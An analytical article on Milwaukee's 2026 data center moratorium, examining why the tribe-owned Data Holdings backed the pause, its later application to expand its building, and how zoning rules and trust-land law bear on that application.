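News reports of the vote gave no separate effective date. If the one-year pause runs from the council's vote, it will expire on about 13 October 2027. It could expire slightly later if it runs from the mayor's signature or official publication. The Department of City Development has until then to draft the permanent rules and get them through the same sequence of hearings.

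## September and October 2026: why Data Holdings supported the pause

Ryan Brooks, the general manager of Data Holdings, spoke in favor of the pause at the City Plan Commission's hearing on 28 September, 15 days before the council adopted it. According to Jannene, he contrasted the tribe's "public data center" with the billion-dollar hyperscale campuses that Microsoft, Oracle and others are building. He described the tribe's data center as modest in scale, solar powered and a good neighbor. The tribe owns the building, so by "public" he presumably meant that outside businesses can rent space there.

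Jannene did not quote Brooks giving an explicit reason for halting new projects, but the contrast between small shared data centers and giant campuses suggests one. If the two affect a city differently, the zoning code should treat them differently, and a pause gives the city time to write such rules. The contrast could also support a narrower pause, like Dane County's, which targeted only hyperscale data centers, but Brooks backed an ordinance that covers both kinds.

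WUWM published its report on the company's position on 22 October, nine days after the council's vote. Morales's headline and summary include the company's support for the one-year pause, but not its reasons. The endorsement came too late to affect the vote, so the September testimony is more relevant to the council's decision.

### How well the contrast holds up

The difference in size is the one best supported by sources outside the company. The radio network Civic Media (2026) also gave the building's floor area as 46,000 square feet, and Jannene judged the 2.46-acre property too small for a hyperscale campus. An unsigned Focal News article put the combined floor area of the four buildings Vantage is constructing in Port Washington at about 60 times that of Data Holdings' building, so each is about 15 times as large on average.

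The difference in electrical power is also large. The directory entry *Data Holdings Data Center* lists 8 megawatts for the site, a small fraction of what a hyperscale campus needs. That number falls between the company's own two figures, but it is weak confirmation because operators often supply the numbers in directories.

However, the difference is in scale, not in whether the computing is for AI. Data Holdings advertises cabinets of up to 30 kilowatts for AI chips. If all 250 cabinets in the suite it opened in about 2019 drew that much, they would need 7.5 megawatts, more than the company's lower figure of 7 megawatts for the whole site. The electrical supply therefore limits how much AI computing the building can hold, and Kirchen reported in early 2025 that the company would probably work to increase it.

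"Solar powered" is the least accurate part of Brooks's description. The panels produce roughly 0.3% of the site's capacity, and Brooks later said the company buys power directly from We Energies, according to Focal News. He may have meant only the company's own cloud servers.

The evidence about Data Holdings' water use comes mainly from the company. A year of water bills would be better evidence of current use than its 2014 LEED rating. Water use also distinguishes Data Holdings from a hyperscale campus less than it once did, because Microsoft has now promised closed-loop cooling too.

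Two people outside the company have said the building caused no trouble with its neighbors. Jannene wrote that the data center had operated without controversy for more than a decade. Alderman Robert Bauman, who lives nearby, told a council committee that nobody had ever complained, and he told Focal News that the building "completely blends in with the neighborhood". Bauman is sympathetic to the company, since his name was on the amendment that would have exempted the tribe.

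The design may explain the lack of noise complaints. Brooks told Focal News that the backup generators are indoors to limit noise and that the site has not needed them in 13 years because it has never lost power. Neighbors have presumably heard the generators only during tests, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of how they would react to a long outage, when the generators would run for hours. Measuring noise at the property line with the generators on and off would give the city a firmer basis for comparing this building with others.

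Brooks put the number of customers at about 80 in September. In November, Focal News reported a similar number, about 70 private companies plus the State of Wisconsin. According to Kirchen, the state has publicly disclosed that it is a customer, so there is little doubt that Data Holdings is a shared center. The customers benefit from the building, but its effects on the neighborhood depend on its equipment and electrical load.

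### How the same building supported both sides

At the same hearing, the entrepreneur Joel Roberts cited Data Holdings' building as a reason to reject the pause, since he thought it showed that the city could already handle data centers. Brooks agreed that the building had worked well in Milwaukee, but saw it as an example of one kind of data center and thought the city still needed time to decide what to do about the others.

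Which conclusion is better depends on who would apply next. If ten developers applied during the year and nine planned buildings as quiet as Data Holdings', the pause would delay nine harmless projects to stop one harmful one. If only two of the ten planned such quiet buildings, it would delay two harmless projects to stop eight harmful ones. One building's record is not enough to tell which case is more realistic.

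Tanya Fonseca, the city's planning manager, did not expect hyperscale campuses in Milwaukee, which is some evidence for Roberts's view. But the developer of the computing facility at Midtown planned up to 10 megawatts in 19,000 square feet, which is some evidence for Brooks's. Small data centers in Milwaukee could therefore differ a good deal from the one Roberts had in mind.

The site's zoning further complicates Roberts's argument. Data Holdings is in a planned development district, which Focal News described as zoning that the city negotiated with the tribe long ago. The council could influence plans for that site, so Data Holdings' good record is weaker evidence about a building that city staff might approve without a hearing. The record best supports reviewing sites individually, as the construction group Building Advantage wanted.

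### What the pause cost the company

The pause probably did little harm to Data Holdings. The company could keep operating and apply to enlarge its building under the exception for planned developments, which was already in the ordinance when Brooks testified.

The company may not have been sure how the moratorium would affect it, though. In November a spokesperson said it was "working with the city to understand how the moratorium applies to the site", according to Focal News' *Potawatomi-Backed Data Center Eyes Expansion in Concordia Despite Milwaukee's Moratorium* (2026). If the company had the same doubts in September, supporting the pause was riskier than it now appears.

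The expansion that Brooks described to Kirchen in early 2025 was on Data Holdings' existing campus, so the pause would be less of an obstacle to it than to a second data center elsewhere in the city.

The pause also did not threaten the hyperscale projects that Brooks had said were good for business. In the same profile, he told Kirchen that many people "would never consider Wisconsin unless Microsoft showed up". Data Holdings had gained interest and some new customers over the previous year as Microsoft's plans drew attention to the region. Microsoft is building in Mount Pleasant, outside Milwaukee's jurisdiction, so Data Holdings could support the city's pause and still benefit from Microsoft's campuses.

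Data Holdings gave up little by endorsing the pause, so its testimony is weak evidence of the company's priorities, since several motives would have led to the same testimony. Concern for the public would be a much stronger explanation if the company had supported an ordinance that clearly blocked its own expansion.

### Concern for sound rules

The simplest explanation is that the company thought Milwaukee needed proper rules and wanted to give the city time to write them. Marina Dimitrijevic, the pause's lead sponsor, made a similar point to Brooks's when she told the council committee that data centers vary dramatically in size and impact, as Jannene reported. Rules that reflected those differences would suit a small, quiet data center.

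Some evidence for this explanation predates the Milwaukee dispute. Kirchen wrote that Brooks embraced the tribe's environmental practices and long-term approach to business, and quoted him as liking that Data Holdings is "mission-driven". The company had also used closed-loop cooling for years before the city's draft rules proposed requiring it for small data centers. These facts make it plausible that Data Holdings was concerned about poorly planned projects, although business profiles tend to favor their subjects.

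Wanting good rules does not by itself explain supporting a pause, because the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce also wanted clear standards but opposed the moratorium. A company would also have to believe that a bad project might be approved before the standards were ready. That would be a reasonable concern for Data Holdings, because a notorious data center elsewhere in Milwaukee could lead the council to write harsher rules for all data centers.

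News reports of the hearing do not mention any specific rule that Brooks asked for. A proposed noise limit or generator cap, especially one that would also bind Data Holdings, would have been stronger evidence that the rules themselves were his main concern.

### Separation from an unpopular industry

Data Holdings also had reason to avoid being confused with the large campuses. In May, Midtown alderman Mark Chambers Jr. said in a statement carried by Civic Media that "data centers" were "a couple of very bad words these days." He said the term made people think of grey buildings covering thousands of acres, with nuisance noise and heavy demands on local water. Public opinion in statewide polls had already turned sharply against large data centers.

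That hostility could hurt a small operator even if its customers were satisfied. Data Holdings was considering a larger building, which would need the votes of council members who had heard hours of testimony against data centers. Supporting the pause let Brooks tell the city's planners, without asking them for a favor, how his building differed from a hyperscale campus. It may also have earned some goodwill with the ordinance's sponsors, whether or not the company sought it.

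This explanation best fits Brooks's reported words, because nearly all of them are about how his building differs from the campuses. Focal News reported that the company's spokesperson drew the same distinction in November, describing the proposed addition as part of an "existing, modestly sized data center rather than a new hyperscale development".

Brooks did not necessarily change his position as public opinion turned, because his 2026 statement is compatible with his earlier enthusiasm for Microsoft. In 2025 he was talking about what a campus in another county would do for his business, and in 2026 about what Milwaukee should allow within its own borders.

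### Advantage over new local competitors

A halt on new data centers could also help a company that already has one. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can give them benefits they cannot easily get on their own, including limits on new competitors. One of his examples was the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

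The benefit to Data Holdings comes from avoiding price cuts and lost sales. Suppose the company rents out 250 cabinets at an average of $1,000 a month each, or $3 million a year. If a new competitor would have forced it to cut rents by 10%, a rule that kept the competitor out for a year would be worth $300,000 to the company.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why very different groups can support such rules. Baptists favored bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass a law that also benefited the bootleggers. At Milwaukee's hearing, neighborhood groups argued that the pause served the public interest, and an existing data center company also supported it.

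The resemblance raises a question about the company's motive. Yandle's theory explains how a business can gain from a rule, but a business that sincerely favors the rule may gain just as much. Nobody appears to have publicly accused Data Holdings of backing the pause to limit competition.

Two features of the ordinance make the question reasonable. The pause covers data centers of every size, including small colocation centers, which compete with Data Holdings more directly than a campus that Microsoft builds for itself. The ordinance also treats some existing operators less favorably than Data Holdings, which could seek an amendment to its existing planned development in order to expand. If the three other small Milwaukee data centers that the Midtown developer listed are not in planned developments, their owners would need the council to create a new district before they could expand.

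Other facts suggest that any advantage would be small. A competitor can build in a suburb that has no moratorium and serve Milwaukee customers over fiber. Fifteen miles of cable adds about 0.12 milliseconds of delay each way, which most businesses would never notice. The directory entry *Data Holdings Data Center* counts 13 data center locations within 50 miles, and Baxtel, another directory, lists Vaultas and Windstream among the operators in the area. Any of them with spare space can still take new customers.

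A competitor that still wants a site in the city can ask for a planned development of its own. That process is slower and riskier than getting a permit from city staff, so the pause still gives existing companies some protection. However, Data Holdings also needs the council's approval to expand.

The timing reduces the benefit further. Data Holdings took about a year to build its own data center, so a competitor that the pause stopped in October 2026 would probably not have opened before late 2027. Brooks told Focal News that only one of Data Holdings' server suites had space left, so the company could take few of the customers such a competitor would have served. Unless it enlarges the building, it would gain mainly by charging higher rents.

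The tax exemptions on trust land probably matter more to Data Holdings' competitive position than the pause does, because they lowered the company's costs before the pause and will keep doing so after it ends.

No colocation company is publicly known to have dropped or delayed a project in Milwaukee because of the pause, which makes the competitive explanation less persuasive. There is some interest in the local market, since another data center company, fifteenfortyseven Critical Systems Realty, calls Milwaukee a "strategic anchor" in its marketing.

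## November and December 2026: Data Holdings applies to expand

Data Holdings' application became public on 9 November 2026, 18 days after Morales reported the company's support for the pause. Jannene reported that the addition would stand immediately west of the existing data center, where the solar panels are now, and that the panels would move to the roof. So far the tribe has asked only for a change to the site's zoning and has not submitted building plans.

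The application gives the purpose as "future expansion of tribal business" on trust land, to raise money for the tribal government's services and programs. That wording could cover almost any business, but Ryan Brooks, the general manager of Data Holdings, told Jannene that the company would operate much as it does today, "just with additional capacity". He said that demand from local companies and institutions had encouraged Data Holdings, and that it was "in the early stages of exploring" an expansion after planning that began several years ago. Specific plans were still several months away.

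### A 59,000-square-foot addition or a 59,000-square-foot building

News reports differ on the size of the expansion. According to Jannene, the application proposes adding 59,000 square feet, which would bring the data center to about 105,000. Three days later, Focal News reported that the building would grow from 46,000 to 59,000 square feet, an addition of 13,000.

The larger addition is very probably correct. Jannene quoted from the application, while the Focal News article did not cite it. The industry directory Baxtel, summarizing a Milwaukee Journal Sentinel report, also described an expansion of up to 59,000 square feet beside the existing 46,000. Focal News may have mistaken the size of the addition for that of the finished building.

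The company's earlier plans also suggest the larger addition. In early 2025 Brooks talked about doubling the floor space, and Native Business had written around 2019 that the site had room for another 40,000 square feet. An addition of 13,000 square feet would fall far short of both. The larger addition would also fit on the property. If it had two stories like the existing building, it would cover about 29,500 square feet, just over a quarter of the 2.46-acre site.

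The words "up to" suggest that 59,000 square feet is a maximum. A company has reason to ask for the most it might need, because a later increase could require another amendment and more hearings. A spokesperson told Focal News that Data Holdings had not settled the project's size or scope.

### Electricity and generators

Reports of the application do not say how much electricity the addition would use. The existing site can supply 7 megawatts to 46,000 square feet, or about 152 watts per square foot. At the same ratio, the two versions would compare as follows:

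| Addition | Total floor area | Estimated total capacity | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59,000 square feet | 105,000 square feet | 16 megawatts | 12,800 |
| 13,000 square feet | 59,000 square feet | 9 megawatts | 7,200 |

The actual figure could be much higher if customers fill the addition with AI chips, or lower if much of the addition is office space. Sixteen megawatts would be only about 3.6 percent of the 450 megawatts planned for Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus. But it would exceed the ten-megawatt threshold for a "large-scale" data center in Savannah's draft ordinance, so the company would have a harder time defending its description of the building as "modestly sized" after the expansion.

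The addition would probably also need backup generators beyond the two diesel generators Baxtel now lists at the site. More generators would produce more noise and exhaust during tests, so the existing building's record of no complaints would be a less reliable guide to how neighbors would react. The spokesperson said the company would plan any expansion with the same attention to sustainability as the current building, which uses closed-loop cooling. That kind of cooling would limit water use but would not reduce the generators' noise or exhaust.

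### Demand for the space

Brooks told Kirchen in early 2025 that the building, then about two-thirds full, would be full within a year. That forecast was slightly optimistic, as one server suite still had room in November 2026. During a tour, Brooks described it as the last free space and the reason for considering an expansion, according to Focal News.

The existing building is nearly full, which is good evidence that the company needs more space but weaker evidence that it needs 59,000 square feet soon. Between early 2025 and November 2026, customers took up at most a third of the building's capacity, equivalent to about 15,000 square feet of its total area. At that rate, filling the larger addition would take roughly six years. The company could build it in phases or fit out one suite at a time, as it did in the existing building.

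The University of Wisconsin is one new source of demand. On 19 November Data Holdings announced that it would provide colocation, disaster recovery and managed infrastructure to UW institutions. The announcement did not include the contract's value or the amount of space the universities would use.

Tadd Smejkal, who directs systems engineering and operations for UW–Madison's IT division, said in the announcement that using existing infrastructure was important to the university. He said the university could meet its needs "without new construction or a hyperscaler-scale AI build-out."

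Smejkal's reason fits awkwardly with Data Holdings' application to more than double the building's size. The university may not need the addition, but its use of existing space leaves less for the next customer, who may need new construction. Sharing a data center can still reduce total construction, since one addition could replace separate server rooms at many organizations.

### How the amendment avoids the pause

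The moratorium bars the city from accepting applications to enlarge data centers, except on properties in planned development districts. The Wgema Campus already has a detailed planned development, and the tribe is asking the council to amend it. The Department of City Development has confirmed receiving the application. The tribe must next submit a full set of development plans and a written narrative, which the city makes public before the hearings. The City Plan Commission and the council's Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee then hold public hearings, the full council votes, and the mayor signs or vetoes the amendment.

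Focal News reported that online records showed the proposal had already gone to the council committee. A hearing may still be some way off, because the committee cannot properly review a building without plans.

Two other Milwaukee cases show how the size of a change affects the process. The City of Milwaukee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for the committee's 16 June session included a minor modification to the Kane Commons development to allow exterior alterations. An addition larger than the original building is a much bigger change. The first amendment to the Bader Philanthropies planned development, which the City of Milwaukee listed for a public hearing at the commission in July, is a closer comparison. It involved bringing three properties with ordinary residential and business zoning into a planned development.

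Data Holdings probably does not need that extra step. The city allowed the solar panels on the western lot through a zoning amendment in 2020, and the new application is to amend the campus's existing plan, so the lot appears to be in the district already. If so, the application qualifies even if the exception is read strictly to cover only land that was in a planned development before the company applied.

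Jannene said the proposal could be the first major test of the moratorium. It mainly tests how the council will use the exception. Robert Bauman and Russell Stamper, who both sponsored the moratorium, sit on the council committee and will have to decide whether to approve a data center that is legally allowed to apply.

The council could refuse the addition or ask for changes, such as a noise limit at the property line or restricted hours for testing generators. The tribe could also offer to cap electrical load, which might avoid the question of whether Wisconsin cities can impose a cap.

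### How the draft rules would classify the addition

Under the draft permanent rules, the result would depend on how the city measures an expansion. The table applies the rules' size tiers to both reported versions of the expansion.

| Version | If the city counts only the addition | If the city counts the whole building |
|---|---|---|
| 59,000-square-foot addition, 105,000 in total | Board of Zoning Appeals | Common Council |
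| 13,000-square-foot addition, 59,000 in total | City staff | Board of Zoning Appeals |

The larger addition would be 1,000 square feet below the draft's 60,000-square-foot threshold if the city counted it separately. Jannene pointed out how close it was and said it was unclear whether the company had chosen the size for that reason. The company gains little from staying below the threshold at this site, because such a large change to a planned development needs the council's approval anyway. The company had also discussed doubling the building more than a year before the first draft of the rules appeared in May 2026.

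The method of counting matters more for other data centers. If the city counted only additions, an owner could build 59,000 square feet and later add another 59,000 without reaching the top tier. Counting the whole building would prevent that, but an owner with 46,000 square feet could then add only 14,000 before needing a site-specific zoning change. The stricter method makes more sense for noise and electricity, since neighbors hear the whole building and the grid has to supply all of it.

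The draft rules would also restrict data centers to land zoned Industrial Heavy, according to Jannene. The Wgema Campus is zoned differently, so the size tiers alone would not determine whether the addition could go ahead. The final rules will have to specify how they apply to existing planned developments.

### Whether city zoning binds trust land

The tribe may not legally need the city's permission. A federal regulation, 25 CFR 1.4, generally prevents state and local governments from applying their zoning to land that the US government holds in trust for a tribe. The regulation makes no exception for land in a city, but the Secretary of the Interior can make local rules apply in specific cases or areas if that is in the best interest of the Indian owner.

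Federal courts have generally taken a similar view. In *Santa Rosa Band of Indians v. Kings County* (1975), an appeals court held that a California county could not enforce its zoning and building codes on trust land. The county had relied on Public Law 280, a 1953 law that gave some states, including California and Wisconsin, jurisdiction over many crimes and private lawsuits on tribal land. In *Bryan v. Itasca County* (1976), the US Supreme Court likewise reasoned that the law did not give states general power to regulate tribes.

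In a more recent Wisconsin case, the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled in 2013 that the Village of Hobart could not charge the Oneida tribe stormwater fees on its trust land. The case concerned fees, not zoning, but it shows that a municipality does not have its usual powers over trust land within its borders.

Milwaukee's position may be stronger than Hobart's because the tribe has cooperated with the city's zoning process. WPR noted that the data center is on trust land, but the city negotiated a planned development for it with the tribe. If the tribe made a binding agreement to follow the city's process, Milwaukee might be able to enforce it even though the zoning code did not apply by itself. Tribes are generally immune from lawsuits unless they or Congress waive that immunity, so enforcement would depend heavily on the agreement's wording.

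The tribe also has practical reasons to use the city's process. A dispute over jurisdiction could delay construction longer than the hearings would, and it could worry customers such as state agencies and universities, which want a reliable site. The tribe runs a casino in Milwaukee, so it needs a working relationship with the city whatever happens to the data center.

If the council rejected the amendment, the tribe could still argue that it never needed approval. It has not publicly threatened to do so, but the possibility gives both sides a reason to negotiate, because a lawsuit could delay the tribe for years and leave the city with no say over the building.

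### Early responses

Bauman has been the most supportive official. He represents the district that includes the campus and chairs the committee that will hear the application. He told Focal News that the moratorium does not apply to properties with detailed planned developments, and he called the existing building "a great product". His praise is relevant to how well the company runs a data center, but the proposed addition is larger than the existing building.

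Marina Dimitrijevic, the pause's lead sponsor, does not appear to have taken a public position on the application, and her earlier statements could support either side. In July, she and Stamper wrote in Urban Milwaukee that the city should get its answers right "before approving projects that could shape our city for generations," which is an argument for finishing the permanent rules first. But Urban Milwaukee also reported that she told colleagues she wanted to balance innovation and economic development with residents' needs, and a public review of a small operator's expansion could do that.

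News reports have not described any organized opposition from neighbors, but this is weak evidence that they approve, because there are no detailed plans to object to yet. At Midtown, opposition grew only once residents learned about the computing facility. Data Holdings has the advantage of a 13-year record in its neighborhood, while the Midtown developer would not name the operator.

The business groups that opposed the pause have no obvious reason to object. One of them, the construction group Building Advantage, wanted the city to review projects one by one, and Data Holdings' application will get a demanding review of that kind. But the groups' letters were not about this expansion, and the groups may still object that other companies have to wait.

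### Whether the application is consistent with backing the pause

The best argument that Brooks has been consistent is that the ordinance he supported already contained the exception his company is now using. Jannene reported the exception on 17 September, 11 days before Brooks testified. A company can reasonably want other developers to face public hearings and a council vote if it accepts the same scrutiny.

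His stated reason for separating Data Holdings from hyperscale campuses also still applies, because even at 105,000 square feet the data center would be a shared facility on a small urban site. The company was open about its interest in growing, which Brooks had discussed in a published profile more than a year before the hearing.

The best argument that the pause is inconsistent is that the reasons for it also apply to this addition. Supporters argued that Milwaukee did not know enough about data centers to approve more of them and needed written standards first. The addition could more than double the electrical load of a building 25 feet from the nearest house. If the city is not ready to judge a new 10,000-square-foot colocation center in a warehouse, it is hard to see why it is ready to judge a 59,000-square-foot addition in a residential neighborhood.

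The timing strengthens this objection. The application became public six weeks after Brooks testified, and a project of this size usually takes some preparation before anyone files for a zoning change. The company was therefore probably already considering the expansion when he called its data center modest in scale. Accounts of the hearing do not mention him telling the commission about it. The earlier profile was public, but commissioners could not be expected to have read it.

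The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of the pause. The application is consistent with a pause meant to keep any data center from going ahead without a public vote, but it works against one meant to stop the industry from growing until the city had standards. The ordinance's text supports the first interpretation, because the council deliberately left a way for data centers to go ahead. Much of the public testimony supports the second.

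The application is consistent with the ordinance Brooks endorsed but in tension with the main argument for it. The charge of hypocrisy would be fair if he had told the city that no data center should expand during the pause, but his reported testimony did not go that far. The criticism that he should have mentioned the expansion is stronger, because knowing about it would have helped the commission judge both his testimony and the exception.

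Data Holdings could still reduce the tension by asking the council not to vote on the addition until the permanent rules are ready, or by agreeing in writing to meet those rules even if its planned development exempted the site. Either promise would require the company to give something up, which the endorsement largely did not.

### The application and the permanent rules in early December

The city had set no hearing dates for the expansion when Jannene reported on it. The City of Milwaukee's web page *City Plan Commission* shows that the commission canceled its 9 November meeting and scheduled the next for 30 November, the last one listed for 2026. Brooks had said that specific plans were several months away, so the first hearing will almost certainly be in 2027.

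If the tribe submitted its plans in March and the review took the usual three to three and a half months, the council could vote in June or early July, before the pause is due to expire in October. The existing building took about a year to build, so an addition on a similar schedule could open in mid-2028 at the earliest.

The permanent rules are also unfinished. As of late November, Urban Milwaukee's latest article on the city's data center regulations was its 9 November report on the expansion. The moratorium therefore remains in force, and the council has not yet agreed on standards for noise, generators or the size of an expansion.

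The order of the two decisions could affect both. If the council adopts the permanent rules first, the pause will end and members can compare the addition with written standards. If it decides on the application first, members will have to negotiate conditions for this site without those standards, and other developers may later ask for the same terms.
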